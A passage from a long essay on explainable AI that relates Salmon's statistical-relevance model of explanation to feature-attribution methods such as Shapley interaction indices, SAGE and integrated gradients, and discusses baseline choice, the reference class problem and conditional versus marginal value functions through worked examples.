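Salmon's partition does separate the models. For exclusive-or it has two cells, one where the inputs differ and the probability of "yes" is 1, and one where they match and it is 0. The additive model has three cells, with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0. Salmon's degree of inhomogeneity, which measures how well a partition separates the outcomes, is 1 for exclusive-or and 0.5 for the additive model. Neither input to exclusive-or is statistically relevant by itself, since knowing that a = 1 leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.5. Salmon's schema handles this because it assigns probabilities to combinations of a and b, and only the combinations are relevant.

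We could again distinguish the two models by computing attributions at other inputs. At (0, 1), the scores are still (0.25, 0.25) for exclusive-or but (−0.25, −0.25) for the additive model. However, the scores at any input add up to the output minus the average output, so attributions for every input would simply contain the table above.

### Interaction indices

A better reply is to give scores to groups of features as well as to single ones. The Shapley interaction index does this. For a pair of features i and j in a model with d features, it is

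$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is how much knowing j changes i's contribution, which equals how much knowing i changes j's. With only two features, S is always empty, so there is only one bracket. At (1, 0) it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for exclusive-or and 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0 for the additive model, so the pair's score distinguishes the two models.

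*Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the scores no longer add up to the total once they cover groups of features. For exclusive-or, they sum to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1, twice the 0.5 to be divided. The Shapley Taylor index restores the correct total by giving each single feature 0 and the pair the whole 0.5, which also seems a better description of exclusive-or.

Even with scores for pairs of features, two different models can get the same list. Suppose one model returns 1 only when all three of its features are present, and another returns 1 when at least two are. We explain the input in which all three are present, against a baseline in which none are. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proves that when a function requires every feature in a set, the index divides the credit equally among the largest groups it scores, so each of the first model's three pairs gets 1/3. For functions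 with a threshold, like the second model, *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives each pair a score of 2/(n(n − 1)), where n is the number of features, which is also 1/3 here. Single features score 0 in both models. The two lists are identical, but the models return different values whenever exactly two features are present.

The older Shapley interaction index separates these two models, but *High Dimensional Model Explanations* shows that it gives every pair of features in a majority function a score of 0, even though they interact. With three features, the bracket for a pair is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, and the two cancel.

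We can rule out such failures by scoring groups of every size, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of features. According to *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025), n features need n(n + 1)/2 terms for groups of up to two, n(n² + 5)/6 for groups of up to three, and 2ⁿ for groups of every size.

| Features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All groups |
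|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 784 (an image of 28 by 28 pixels) | 307,720 | 80,315,704 | about $10^{236}$ |

The shorter lists are complete only if the model has no interactions larger than the ones they include. The complete list has 2ⁿ entries, so if the features are binary, it is as long as the model's table of outputs.

### The full table of a deterministic model

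Most classifiers are deterministic. They return the same label every time they receive the same input, so the probability of each label given the whole input is always 0 or 1. Salmon doubted that "Nature is so accommodating" as to allow such probabilities everywhere.

The partition then has only two cells for any one label, since Salmon merges cells with equal probabilities. For "horse", one cell contains all the inputs for which the model returns "horse" and the other contains the rest. But we can't define the first cell as "the inputs the model labels 'horse'", just as we can't divide Salmon's urn by colour. We have to define it by features of the inputs, and if the model follows no simple rule, that means listing the inputs. In that case, the exact partition is the model's full input-output table.

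This table includes everything Salmon asked for, since it gives the output for every member of the reference class. But it is far too large for anyone to read, even if the inputs are small black-and-white images.

One could object that the trained network is a compact description of the table, since its weights determine the cell for every input. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher would presumably agree, because they accept a deduction from the weights as an explanation. The network is a shorter explanation than the table but no easier to grasp, because a person who can't survey the table usually can't survey the weights either.

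Sometimes a single sentence can state the whole partition. The invented classifier in the SHAP example returned "horse" exactly when a photograph had both the outline of a horse and the watermark. That rule is more informative than the scores of 0.27 and 0.37, which don't show that both features were necessary. The case for a list of scores is strongest when the partition is too complicated to state this way and some information has to be left out. Even then, one number per feature is only one way to shorten the table, and it discards the combinations of features that define Salmon's cells.

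### Sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck

Merging cells whose probabilities are nearly equal also shortens the table. This merging has a precise form in information theory, through a result that connects Salmon's partition with an older idea in statistics.

A sufficient statistic for Y is a function T of the data X that keeps everything X can tell us about Y:

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid T(X)).$$

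A sufficient statistic is minimal if we can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, so it contains no more information than sufficiency requires. For exclusive-or, the pair (a, b) is sufficient but not minimal, while a statistic that records only whether a and b differ is both. For the additive model, the minimal sufficient statistic is a − b, whose three possible values correspond to the three cells.

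Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, proves the general result that Salmon's homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. Such a partition is sufficient because its cells are homogeneous, and minimal because cells with equal probabilities are merged.

Shalizi and Crutchfield had already stated the equivalence in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (2000), leaving the proof for elsewhere. They had been working on "causal states", which group histories that give the same probabilities for the future. *Computational Mechanics* proves that these states are minimal sufficient statistics. Shalizi recalls coming across a later book of Salmon's in 1998 and being unhappy to find that Salmon had reached the same construction first.

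Shalizi and Crutchfield also linked Salmon's cells to the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had recently proposed. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y. The method looks for a compressed version of X, written X̃, that minimises

$$I(\tilde{X}; X) - \beta\, I(\tilde{X}; Y).$$

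The first term measures how much X̃ retains about the input, and the second measures how well X̃ predicts Y. The number β sets how much weight prediction gets.

In the three-penny example, keeping all three cells takes 1.58 bits and provides 0.35 bits about heads. Merging the fair penny with the one biased towards heads saves 0.67 bits and loses only 0.10 bits about heads, so the formula favours the merged partition over the full one if β is below about 6.8. As β grows without limit, any loss of predictive information outweighs the bits saved, and the method gives Salmon's partition. At lower values it gives an approximation to that partition, with an explicit measure of the loss. Shalizi and Crutchfield thought the method suited data compression better than the study of natural processes, where they saw no reason to discard predictive information at an arbitrary rate of exchange.

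Räz uses the bottleneck to apply Salmon's model to deep networks. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that training leads a network's layers to solve the bottleneck problem, with the target as Y. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then reported in 2017 that the layers first gain information about the target, in a fitting phase, and then lose information about the input, in a longer compression phase. This compression was supposed to explain why networks do well on new data. If this is right, a trained network approximates Salmon's cells in its hidden layers, and statistical relevance describes what it has learned.

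Räz applies Salmon's model to what networks learn about the target, and his theorem is about partitions of inputs. The theorem does not support treating a list of scores for one output as a statistical-relevance explanation. A network could learn a perfect partition while its attributions still failed to distinguish exclusive-or from an additive function.

Saxe, Bansal, Dapello and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested the bottleneck theory's claims about the two phases of training, the benefit of compression, and the origin of compression in the randomness of training. They found that none of these claims holds in general. Compression depended mainly on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, and appeared with tanh but not with ReLU, which is more common in modern networks. Tanh flattens out at both ends, so many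 different inputs end up with nearly the same value, while ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the ReLU networks still did well on new data, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) adds that compression can also occur in networks that generalise poorly.

Later results are mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites one study that found compression even with ReLU, on tasks that mix relevant and irrelevant information, and another that found both phases in VGG16, an image classifier. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) lists competing explanations of compression, including noise in training and techniques such as dropout that restrict the network, and concludes that compression is not universal. Other researchers have kept the general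 idea but changed the details. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* redefines the quantities so that compression appears where the standard version shows none, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats the training of language models as lossy compression.

Saxe and colleagues' updated paper may contain the most useful finding for Räz's purposes. When only part of the input is relevant to the task, the hidden layers do compress the irrelevant part, even if their total information about the input keeps rising. This happens while they are fitting the data, not in a later phase. Salmon's rule requires discarding irrelevant differences, but not at any particular point in training.

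The link to Salmon can also hold without any claim about hidden layers. If a network returned the exact probabilities of the target for every input, then inputs with the same output would form Salmon's cells by his definition. Real networks only approximate those probabilities, but we can test how closely they do so without measuring information in the layers.

### Greeno's measure of explanatory strength

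The psychologist James Greeno, whose paper appears alongside Salmon's in the 1971 book, used mutual information to measure how much a theory explains. *Theoretical Entities in Statistical Explanation* (1970) defines the information that a theory transmits between the variables S that do the explaining and the variables M that we want to explain, such as a patient's fever and cough. In terms of their uncertainties, it is

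$$I(S; M) = H(S) + H(M) - H(S \times M).$$

Shalizi points out that this equals the information in Salmon's cells alone, because the cells are a sufficient statistic. The strength is 0.35 bits for the three pennies, whichever penny produced the head. It is 1 bit for exclusive-or and 0.5 bits for the additive model.

Greeno meant to rate theories rather than explanations of single events. *Evaluation of statistical hypotheses using information transmitted* (1970) argues that a theory's overall explanatory power is less problematic to evaluate and a better guide to the state of our knowledge. But oddly, if someone explains a series of heads and tails by saying that the coin was fair, Greeno's measure gives the explanation a strength of 0. Shalizi thinks Greeno would have to accept this, and also that no stronger explanation is possible.

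In *On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation* (1987), James Woodward raises a more serious objection, that explanatory power should not depend on how often the initial conditions occur. Suppose the players use the fair penny for 98 of every 100 tosses and each biased penny for one. The strength falls from 0.35 bits to about 0.01, although each penny behaves as before.

Global importance measures, which score features over a whole data set, come close to dividing up Greeno's quantity. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced one called SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. SAGE measures how much a set of features reduces a model's prediction error, compared with always making the average prediction, and applies the Shapley formula to that reduction. If the error measure is cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers, and the model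 is the best possible, the reduction is exactly I(Y; X_S), where X_S is the set of features. The SAGE scores then add up to Greeno's strength for the full set.

In the pennies example, SAGE correctly gives the penny 0.35 bits and the hand 0, because its average includes the tosses in which the penny makes a difference. It also avoids two errors that Covert and colleagues find in simpler measures. If the target is the exclusive-or of a and b, testing each feature alone gives both a score of zero. Removing one feature at a time overstates their importance, because losing either one loses the full bit, and the two scores add up to twice the information available. SAGE gives each feature half a bit.

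Woodward's objection also applies to SAGE, because its scores depend on how common each kind of case is. That seems acceptable if we want to know how much a model gains from a feature over a particular population, but not if we want to know what the feature does in the cases where it matters. Averaging over the population also loses the direction of each effect. If we change the target from "yes" when a and b differ to "yes" when they match, each feature still gets half a bit, although the correct answer changes for every input.

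## Choosing the reference class or baseline

When a method explains a single output by comparing it with an average, its scores depend on which cases are averaged, as SAGE scores do, and somebody has to choose those cases. Integrated gradients requires a baseline rather than an average, and choosing one raises much the same difficulty. Philosophers of probability have discussed this difficulty since the nineteenth century as the reference class problem.

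### One case in many classes

A single case belongs to many classes, an attribute can have a different probability in each of them, and it is often unclear which probability applies to the case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, and only 10 of them paid. Of the 10 scouts in the crowd, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. Alfred is a Canadian scout, the only one there. The probability that he got in without paying is 99 per cent if we go by the whole crowd, 10 per cent if we go by the scouts and 33 per cent if we go by the Canadians. (Taken literally, the figures show that Alfred did pay. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both. With 20 payers the puzzle stands.)

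Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. The narrowest class here contains only Alfred. The next candidates are the scouts and the Canadians, and neither is usefully narrower than the other, because neither contains the other. Reichenbach knew that his rule left room for choice, and thought practical considerations often settle the choice.

Salmon's rule of choosing the broadest homogeneous class doesn't solve the problem with Alfred either. If scouting and nationality are both relevant, the rule requires dividing by both, which leaves Alfred alone in his class again. Salmon admitted that his rule can fail even with unlimited data, as it does in his urn example for the draw that is both prime and even. Roth and Tolbert add that, in practice, nobody can verify homogeneity from finite data, since it concerns every possible way of dividing the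 class.

Sometimes the better class is clear. Roth and Tolbert also describe an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she probably judged by race. But Franklin was a member. All the attendants wore uniforms, so wearing a uniform screens off race, in Salmon's terms.

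Salmon thought the single case was a special problem only for people who treat probabilities as frequencies or as propensities (tendencies of a physical set-up). Someone who treats them as degrees of belief can simply have a degree of belief about Alfred. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every common interpretation of probability, including this one, has its own version of the problem. If statistics should constrain our belief about Alfred, we still have to choose among three figures. If nothing constrains that belief, any number is allowed, and it's hard to see why anyone should act on it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on Hájek to make the same point against replacing propensities with degrees of belief. On this view, the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

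Hájek thought part of the problem goes away if we treat all probabilities as conditional. There is then one probability that Alfred paid given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and we needn't look for an unconditional one. But Hájek conceded that we still have to decide which conditional probability to rely on.

### One application against three backgrounds

Attribution scores are conditional in the same way. Suppose a lender scores loan applications with the model

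$$f = 2a + b,$$

where a is the applicant's income in tens of thousands and b is the number of years in their current job. The lender approves applications that score at least 11.5. One applicant earns 30,000 and has been in her job for five years, so her input is (3, 5), the model returns 11, and she just misses out.

For a linear model, integrated gradients gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline value. SHAP with the marginal value function does the same but uses the feature's background mean instead of the baseline value.

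| Compared with | Values of (a, b) | Model's output there | Income score | Job score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A zero baseline | (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| All applicants (means) | (2, 2) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Approved applicants (means) | (4, 4) | 12 | −2 | 1 |

The model and the application are the same in every row. Income ranks first compared with the zero baseline and second compared with all applicants. Compared with approved applicants, it counts against her.

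All three rows are correct. The applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved one, so her income raises the output relative to the first group and lowers it relative to the second. It would be a mistake to tell her that income helped her application without naming the comparison group.

We don't know whether Alfred paid, but in her case we know that the model returned 11. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, notes that Salmon and James Fetzer separated a predictive version of the problem from an explanatory one, where we want to explain something that we already know happened. The explanatory version applies to attribution methods. Changing the background doesn't make us any less sure of the output, but it changes the difference that the scores have to account for, which is 11, 5 or −1 in the table.

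A change of sign can matter a lot in medicine. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) consider a network that separates healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease, with the volume of the hippocampus as one feature. Researchers looking for markers of disease would like to learn from the sign of its score which diagnosis a larger volume favours. According to Morasso and colleagues, the common practice is to keep only the absolute values. For our applicant, this would turn −2 and 1 into 2 and 1, hiding that her income had counted against her.

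### The usual baselines

Most users of integrated gradients take a standard baseline, meant to represent an input with nothing in it, rather than choosing a comparison group. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several of these baselines for image classifiers, the assumptions implicit in each, and how they relate to what it means for a feature to be missing. A baseline has to be an input the model can accept, so every value in it could also be an ordinary value of that feature.

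The best-known case is a black baseline image. If a pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in integrated gradients is 0, and so is the score, however steep the slope. In a photograph of a black horse, the fully black pixels of the horse therefore score 0 even if the classifier relies on them, while a bright watermark has about the largest factor possible. Shapley values computed with a single black baseline also give those pixels a score of 0, because replacing a value with itself doesn't change the model's output.

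A score of 0 is reasonable if we want to compare the photograph with a black image, since the horse's pixels are the same in both and can't account for a difference between the outputs. But most people who look at the map don't have this comparison in mind, and are likely to conclude that the classifier ignored the horse.

Other image baselines move the blind spot or bring in new problems:

- A white or mean-colour image has the same effect on white pixels or on pixels of the mean colour.
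- A blurred copy of the photograph leaves smooth areas nearly unchanged, so a clear sky scores close to 0 whatever its role. If the blur is light, the horse may still be recognisable to the classifier.
- Random noise has no single blind colour, but each new draw gives a different map.
- A "maximum distance" image sets each pixel as far as possible from its actual value. No pixel then matches its baseline, but every photograph has a different baseline, which makes scores hard to compare across photographs.

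A text model turns each word into a vector, called an embedding. The baseline may be a vector of zeros, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' question classifier, or the embedding of the padding token, a filler that makes short texts as long as the others and seems close to "no word here". But a text made entirely of padding is probably unlike anything in the training data, because padding usually appears only at one end of a text and developers often make models ignore it. The straight line from padding to a real word also passes through vectors that correspond to no word.

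In tabular data, a baseline of zero sometimes makes no sense, as with an applicant aged 0. If the developers have rescaled every column to have a mean of zero, the zero baseline is the mean. The mean may describe nobody, such as an applicant with 1.6 children and a home-ownership value of 0.4. With a mean baseline, anyone with an average income will also get an income score of 0.

A case from the training data at least has realistic values, but the scores then depend on which case we pick. Our applicant gets scores of 4 and −1 when compared with somebody at (1, 6), but −4 and 4 when compared with somebody at (5, 1).

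Morasso and colleagues argue that a baseline should be neutral for the network, so it should lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class over another. They also warn against baselines far from the data, because the scores then mostly reflect that distance and look much the same for members of both classes. With the zero baseline, for example, everyone with an income and a job gets two positive scores, whether or not the lender approves them.

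Neutrality alone doesn't determine the scores, though. The lender's decision boundary is the line 2a + b = 11.5. One point on it is (3, 5.5), which gives our applicant scores of 0 and −0.5 and attributes the whole shortfall to her time in the job. Another is (3.25, 5), which gives −0.5 and 0 and attributes the whole shortfall to her income. Morasso and colleagues add a criterion that selects one boundary point for each input, and they tested their search procedure on synthetic data. The scores then depend largely on that criterion. Their baseline is also a borderline application rather than one with its information missing, so the scores explain specifically why this application didn't reach the boundary.

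### Experiments that compare baselines

Researchers need a way to grade the resulting maps to compare baselines by experiment. The two most popular measures are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces an image's pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how fast the model's output for the class falls. Insertion starts with all the pixels replaced and restores them in the same order. A good map should give a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The difference between the two scores is sometimes called DiffID.

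*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used DiffID to compare three baselines, namely a zero image, an image of the mean colour and a blurred copy of the input. The test used the image classifier ResNet18 and 500 labelled photographs from ImageNet. The paper tested plain integrated gradients, guided integrated gradients and its own spectral method. The last two are variants that follow a different path from baseline to input.

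| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score for plain integrated gradients nearly doubles when a blurred copy replaces the zero image. The spectral method varies much less, with a range of 0.03 against 0.15. But each method does best with a different baseline, so these figures don't support any one baseline over the others. The ranking of the methods also changes with the baseline. The guided variant is the best of the three with the mean colour and the worst with the blurred copy.

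Earlier comparisons don't identify a single best baseline either. Morasso and colleagues cite one study in which mean images gave better results than a zero baseline, and they report that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found no best choice among zero, noise, blurred and maximum-distance baselines.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with its own variant of integrated gradients. On EVA-02, a vision model, five uniform images (zeros, ones, a random colour, the channel means and the channel medians) had deletion scores between 0.537 and 0.538. A baseline made by shuffling windows of the image did worse, at 0.659. But on AIC, another measure, where higher is better, the shuffled baseline scored 0.913 and the zero baseline 0.891. The paper concludes that the effects of the baseline depend on the model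 and follow no general pattern. The agreement among uniform images is somewhat reassuring, but the scores are averages over many images, so a black baseline and a white one could hide different parts of every photograph and still score the same.

A more basic difficulty is that deletion and insertion need baselines too, because something has to replace the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and different replacements, including fixed values, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

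They also proved that this happens with linear models. If the measure sets removed features to zero, integrated gradients is among the best methods. If it adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, plain saliency and SmoothGrad are the best. We can see why in the lending model. For an applicant at (2, 5), setting income to zero lowers the output by 4 and setting years in the job to zero lowers it by 5, so a good method must rank years in the job first. Adding noise to income changes the output by 1 on average, and adding it to years in the job changes the output by 0.5. These amounts depend only on the weights, so the slopes now give the right order.

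Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images so heavily altered that they were unlike the training data. They looked for a replacement that would remove information and still leave realistic images, but none of the existing ones did both. For most of the replacements they checked, the model confidently assigned a class to an image made up only of the replacement, so the "empty" image wasn't neutral. They propose generating a replacement image for each model, chosen so that it produces no activity in the model's second-to-last layer, which improves the trade-off.

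The high DiffID of integrated gradients with a blurred baseline could therefore mean that its maps are more accurate about which pixels matter, or only that they suit the way the measure removes pixels. Even a perfect deletion test could not settle whether our applicant should compare herself with all applicants or with the approved ones.

### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is right, we could average the scores from many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that do this. The best known is Expected Gradients, which uses the same formula as GradientSHAP and usually draws its baselines from the training data. The averages are more stable than scores from one baseline, and one poor choice can't ruin them.

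However, averaging needs a population to draw the baselines from. For the linear lending model, the scores against all applicants and against approved applicants are both averages of this kind, and income's score has opposite signs in the two. Averaging therefore replaces the problem of choosing a baseline with the original problem of choosing a reference class. I think this is still an improvement, because the people involved can make sense of a comparison with approved applicants, but usually not of one with a vector of zeros.

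Averaging over a reference class can also hide differences within it. Suppose half of all applicants have an income of 1, half have an income of 5, and our applicant has an income of 3. Her income scores 4 against each member of the poorer half and −4 against each member of the richer half, so its average score is 0. The average would also be 0 if everybody had an income of 3. We can tell these cases apart fairly easily here by looking at the scores against each group before averaging them.

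With photographs, the results may even be misleading. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. One possible reason is that a randomly chosen photograph differs from the input almost everywhere, so very few pixels differ little enough to keep their scores low.

*FRInGe* also mentions a more successful case from particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. Physicists searching for a signal want to know how it differs from background events, so they had a definite comparison in mind before they computed any scores. This may explain the success better than the averaging does.

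### Letting the question fix the contrast

Another reply is that the person asking should choose the comparison. In 2020 Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly argued that Shapley values should be read as contrastive explanations, which explain an output relative to a distribution of reference inputs. Each distribution then corresponds to a different question, so the three rows for our applicant no longer conflict.

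Watson's *Rational Shapley Values* (2022) adopts Merrick and Taly's general value function and develops it in detail. He objects that SHAP always explains the difference between an output and the average output, even if the user wants to know something else. Someone with an average credit score may want to know why it isn't higher, but a comparison with the average leaves nothing to explain, since the attributions must add up to about zero.

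Watson therefore lets the user specify a "relevant subspace", the set of cases that the comparison may use. A case belongs to it if it meets these conditions:

- its output is one of the contrasting outcomes the user has named, such as "approved" instead of "rejected";
- the features that the user wants to condition on have values drawn from a distribution she specifies, which may keep them close to her own;
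- the other features vary in a way that is plausible given those values.

His method then searches for the explanation that is most useful for a decision the user faces. A rejected applicant might have to decide whether to sue the lender for bias. If E is the evidence and $h_j$ are the possible states of affairs, here "biased" and "not biased", the expected utility of an action a is

$$\sum_j p(h_j \mid E)\, u(a, h_j),$$

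where u measures how good the action would be in each state. A person who wants to improve her chances next time has different actions to choose from, such as raising her income, so a different explanation may suit her. Watson insists that this isn't relativism. Some explanations are better than others, he holds, but only for a given person and purpose.

I think this is the best reply, and Salmon also used the question to choose the reference class. It works well for our applicant if she asks why she scored 11 when approved applicants average 12.

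Her question may be less precise than that. Suppose she asks, "Why was I rejected instead of approved?" Some of the approved applicants have low incomes but have kept their jobs for a long time, with average values of (2, 9). The model gives them 13. Compared with them, our applicant scores 2 for income and −4 for her time in the job. Compared with all approved applicants, she scored −2 and 1. Both comparisons use only approved applicants, but she could conclude from one that she should earn more and from the other that she should stay longer in her job. Naming a contrasting outcome isn't enough to choose between them. Watson's other conditions can settle the choice, but they require the user to say which features to hold fixed and how the others may vary, and not every user will have a view on this.

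The choice of comparison group can also hide a feature's influence. Watson observes that if somebody compares herself only with people of a similar age and income, those features in effect score zero. That may be what she wants. But if a lender compares every rejected woman only with other women, sex will score zero in all their explanations, even if the model uses it. An auditor looking for bias would need a comparison group that includes men. The right group therefore depends on who is asking, and a lender that explains its own decisions has some reason to pick a group that makes it look good.

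Contrasts are harder to specify for images. Someone who asks why a classifier returned "horse" instead of "car" could use photographs of cars as the background, and that comparison group has a clear meaning. But unlike two people's incomes, the top left pixels of two photographs don't correspond to each other, so comparing them mostly isn't meaningful.

### Deep networks and the reference class problem

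Buchholz suggests that deep neural networks can sometimes overcome the reference class problem by themselves. He is concerned with the predictive version of the problem, which he illustrates with the trial of Charles Shonubi. Customs officers caught Shonubi at Kennedy Airport with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence showed at least seven earlier smuggling trips. To sentence him, the court needed an estimate of the total amount he had smuggled. The estimate for the earlier trips used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. The problem is to justify using that class rather than another that included Shonubi, such as all smugglers at the airport, all Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, where he had his day job.

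Some writers treat this as a problem of choosing variables for a statistical model. Narrowness conflicts with reliability here too. Each added variable narrows the class, but with too many variables and too few cases, most models overfit, meaning they fit accidents of the data and predict new cases badly.

Buchholz argues that deep networks can avoid this conflict when they are trained on very many features and observations. Such networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. He reasons that a network that has reduced its error to the minimum must use every relevant feature, because adding a missing one would reduce the error further. The usual training algorithm also tends towards simple solutions with small weights, so irrelevant features get little or no weight. If both claims hold, the network has in effect found a class defined by all the relevant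 features and no others. Buchholz limits this conclusion to networks that reach the minimum and work reliably, and he accepts that the problem remains in many other settings.

The step from minimum error to "every relevant feature" looks doubtful to me. Suppose that every photograph of a horse in the training data has the watermark and no other photograph does. A classifier that uses only the watermark makes no errors on these data, so learning the shape of a horse can't reduce its error. The preference for simple solutions could even favour the watermark. Testing the classifier on new photographs wouldn't expose the omission if they came from the same source.

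Roth and Tolbert reject the claim for a different reason. Equally accurate networks often make different predictions for the same people, but we would expect them to agree if each had found the right class for each person. They think the problem can't be solved for one individual but becomes more manageable when a model makes predictions for many people.

Suppose two models predict whether patients will return to hospital. For one group of a thousand patients, the first predicts an average risk of 40 per cent and the second 20 per cent. This group is a reference class, and we can count how many of its members return. If 250 do, the first prediction is 15 points too high and the second is 5 points too low. No count can match both predictions, so at least one model needs correcting. So two models can't remain equally well supported by the data while they disagree widely about many people.

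Attributions have no such check. The lender could follow thousands of borrowers, find that its model predicts repayment perfectly, and still have three sets of scores for our applicant. No fact about who repaid would count against any of them, because the sets differ only in what she is compared with. Buchholz himself says that a prediction can rest on the colours of individual pixels, but an explanation needs a reference class defined by features that people can understand.

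## Removing a feature by conditioning or by intervention

After settling the reference class, a SHAP user still has to choose between the conditional and the marginal value function. When features are related, as a barometer reading and air pressure are, the two functions can give different scores for the same model, input and population.

### Two value functions

With $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown features, the conditional and marginal value functions are

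$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) explains the difference using a small table with one row per case. For the conditional version, we keep only the rows that match the input on the known features, and average the model's outputs for them. For the marginal version, we keep every row, overwrite the known features with the input's values, and run the model on the altered rows. The unknown features in each row are left unchanged, so they keep their relations to one another but lose any relation to the known features.

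If the known features are independent of the unknown ones, both procedures give the same average. Otherwise the matching rows differ from the rest in their unknown features too, and only the conditional average reflects this. Many papers call the conditional version "observational" and the marginal version "interventional".

### A model that ignores the barometer

Suppose a model predicts storms from two binary features. P is 1 if the air pressure has dropped, and R is 1 if the barometer reading has fallen. Each feature is 1 on half of all days, and the two agree on 90 per cent of days. The model returns P and does not use R. On a day when both are 1, the value functions are as follows.

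| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P only | 1 | 1 |
| R only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P and R | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal versions differ only when R is the one known feature. The pressure has dropped on 90 per cent of the days when the reading has fallen, so the conditional average is 0.9. The marginal version sets R to 1 on every day, which changes neither the pressure nor the output.

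With the conditional version, P adds 0.5 if we learn it first and 0.1 if we learn it second, so its score is the average, 0.3. R adds 0.4 if we learn it first and 0 if we learn it second, so its score is 0.2. With the marginal version, P scores 0.5 and R scores 0.

R is relevant to the output, but P screens it off, as in the earlier storm example, so R has no role under Salmon's rule. The conditional version uses Salmon's probabilities but still gives R two fifths of the credit.

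The marginal version satisfies Salmon's rule here, but with different probabilities from his. Its value of 0.5 for R alone is the average output we would get by setting the reading to 1 ourselves, whereas among days with a fallen reading the output is 1 nine times in ten. Salmon needed the same distinction between finding a value and setting it in his example of the cancelled performance.

The two versions also differ on a day when the pressure has dropped but the barometer is stuck. The model still returns 1. The marginal scores are still 0.5 for P and 0 for R, but the conditional scores are 0.7 and −0.2. Someone who saw only the conditional scores could easily think that the model had used the barometer as evidence against a storm.

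### When the two features always agree

Now suppose the barometer never errs, so P and R agree every day. Knowing either one then raises the expected output to 1, and the conditional scores are 0.25 each. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this case as its first example, with a model that returns one of two binary inputs that always match. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review of estimation methods, gives a similar example with a linear model and remarks that crediting an unused feature can feel unnatural.

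Salmon's rule no longer removes the barometer. P screens off R only if P still makes a difference once we know R, and now it can't. His partition has two cells, which we can describe equally well by whether the pressure dropped or by whether the reading fell.

A second model that returns R and ignores P would have the same output as the first on every day in the reference class. We therefore couldn't tell from statistics about those days which feature a model uses, and the conditional scores for P and R are 0.25 each for both models. The marginal score is 0.5 for the feature a model uses and 0 for the other. To compute the marginal scores, we have to run the model on a day that never occurs, with low pressure and a high reading or the reverse.

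A follower of Salmon could try to reach the same result by enlarging the reference class to include such days. If the class contained all four combinations equally often, R would be irrelevant to the first model's output and P to the second's. But Salmon meant his probabilities to be frequencies in the world, and the probabilities in this enlarged class would be frequencies among inputs we made up.

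### Inputs as causes of the output

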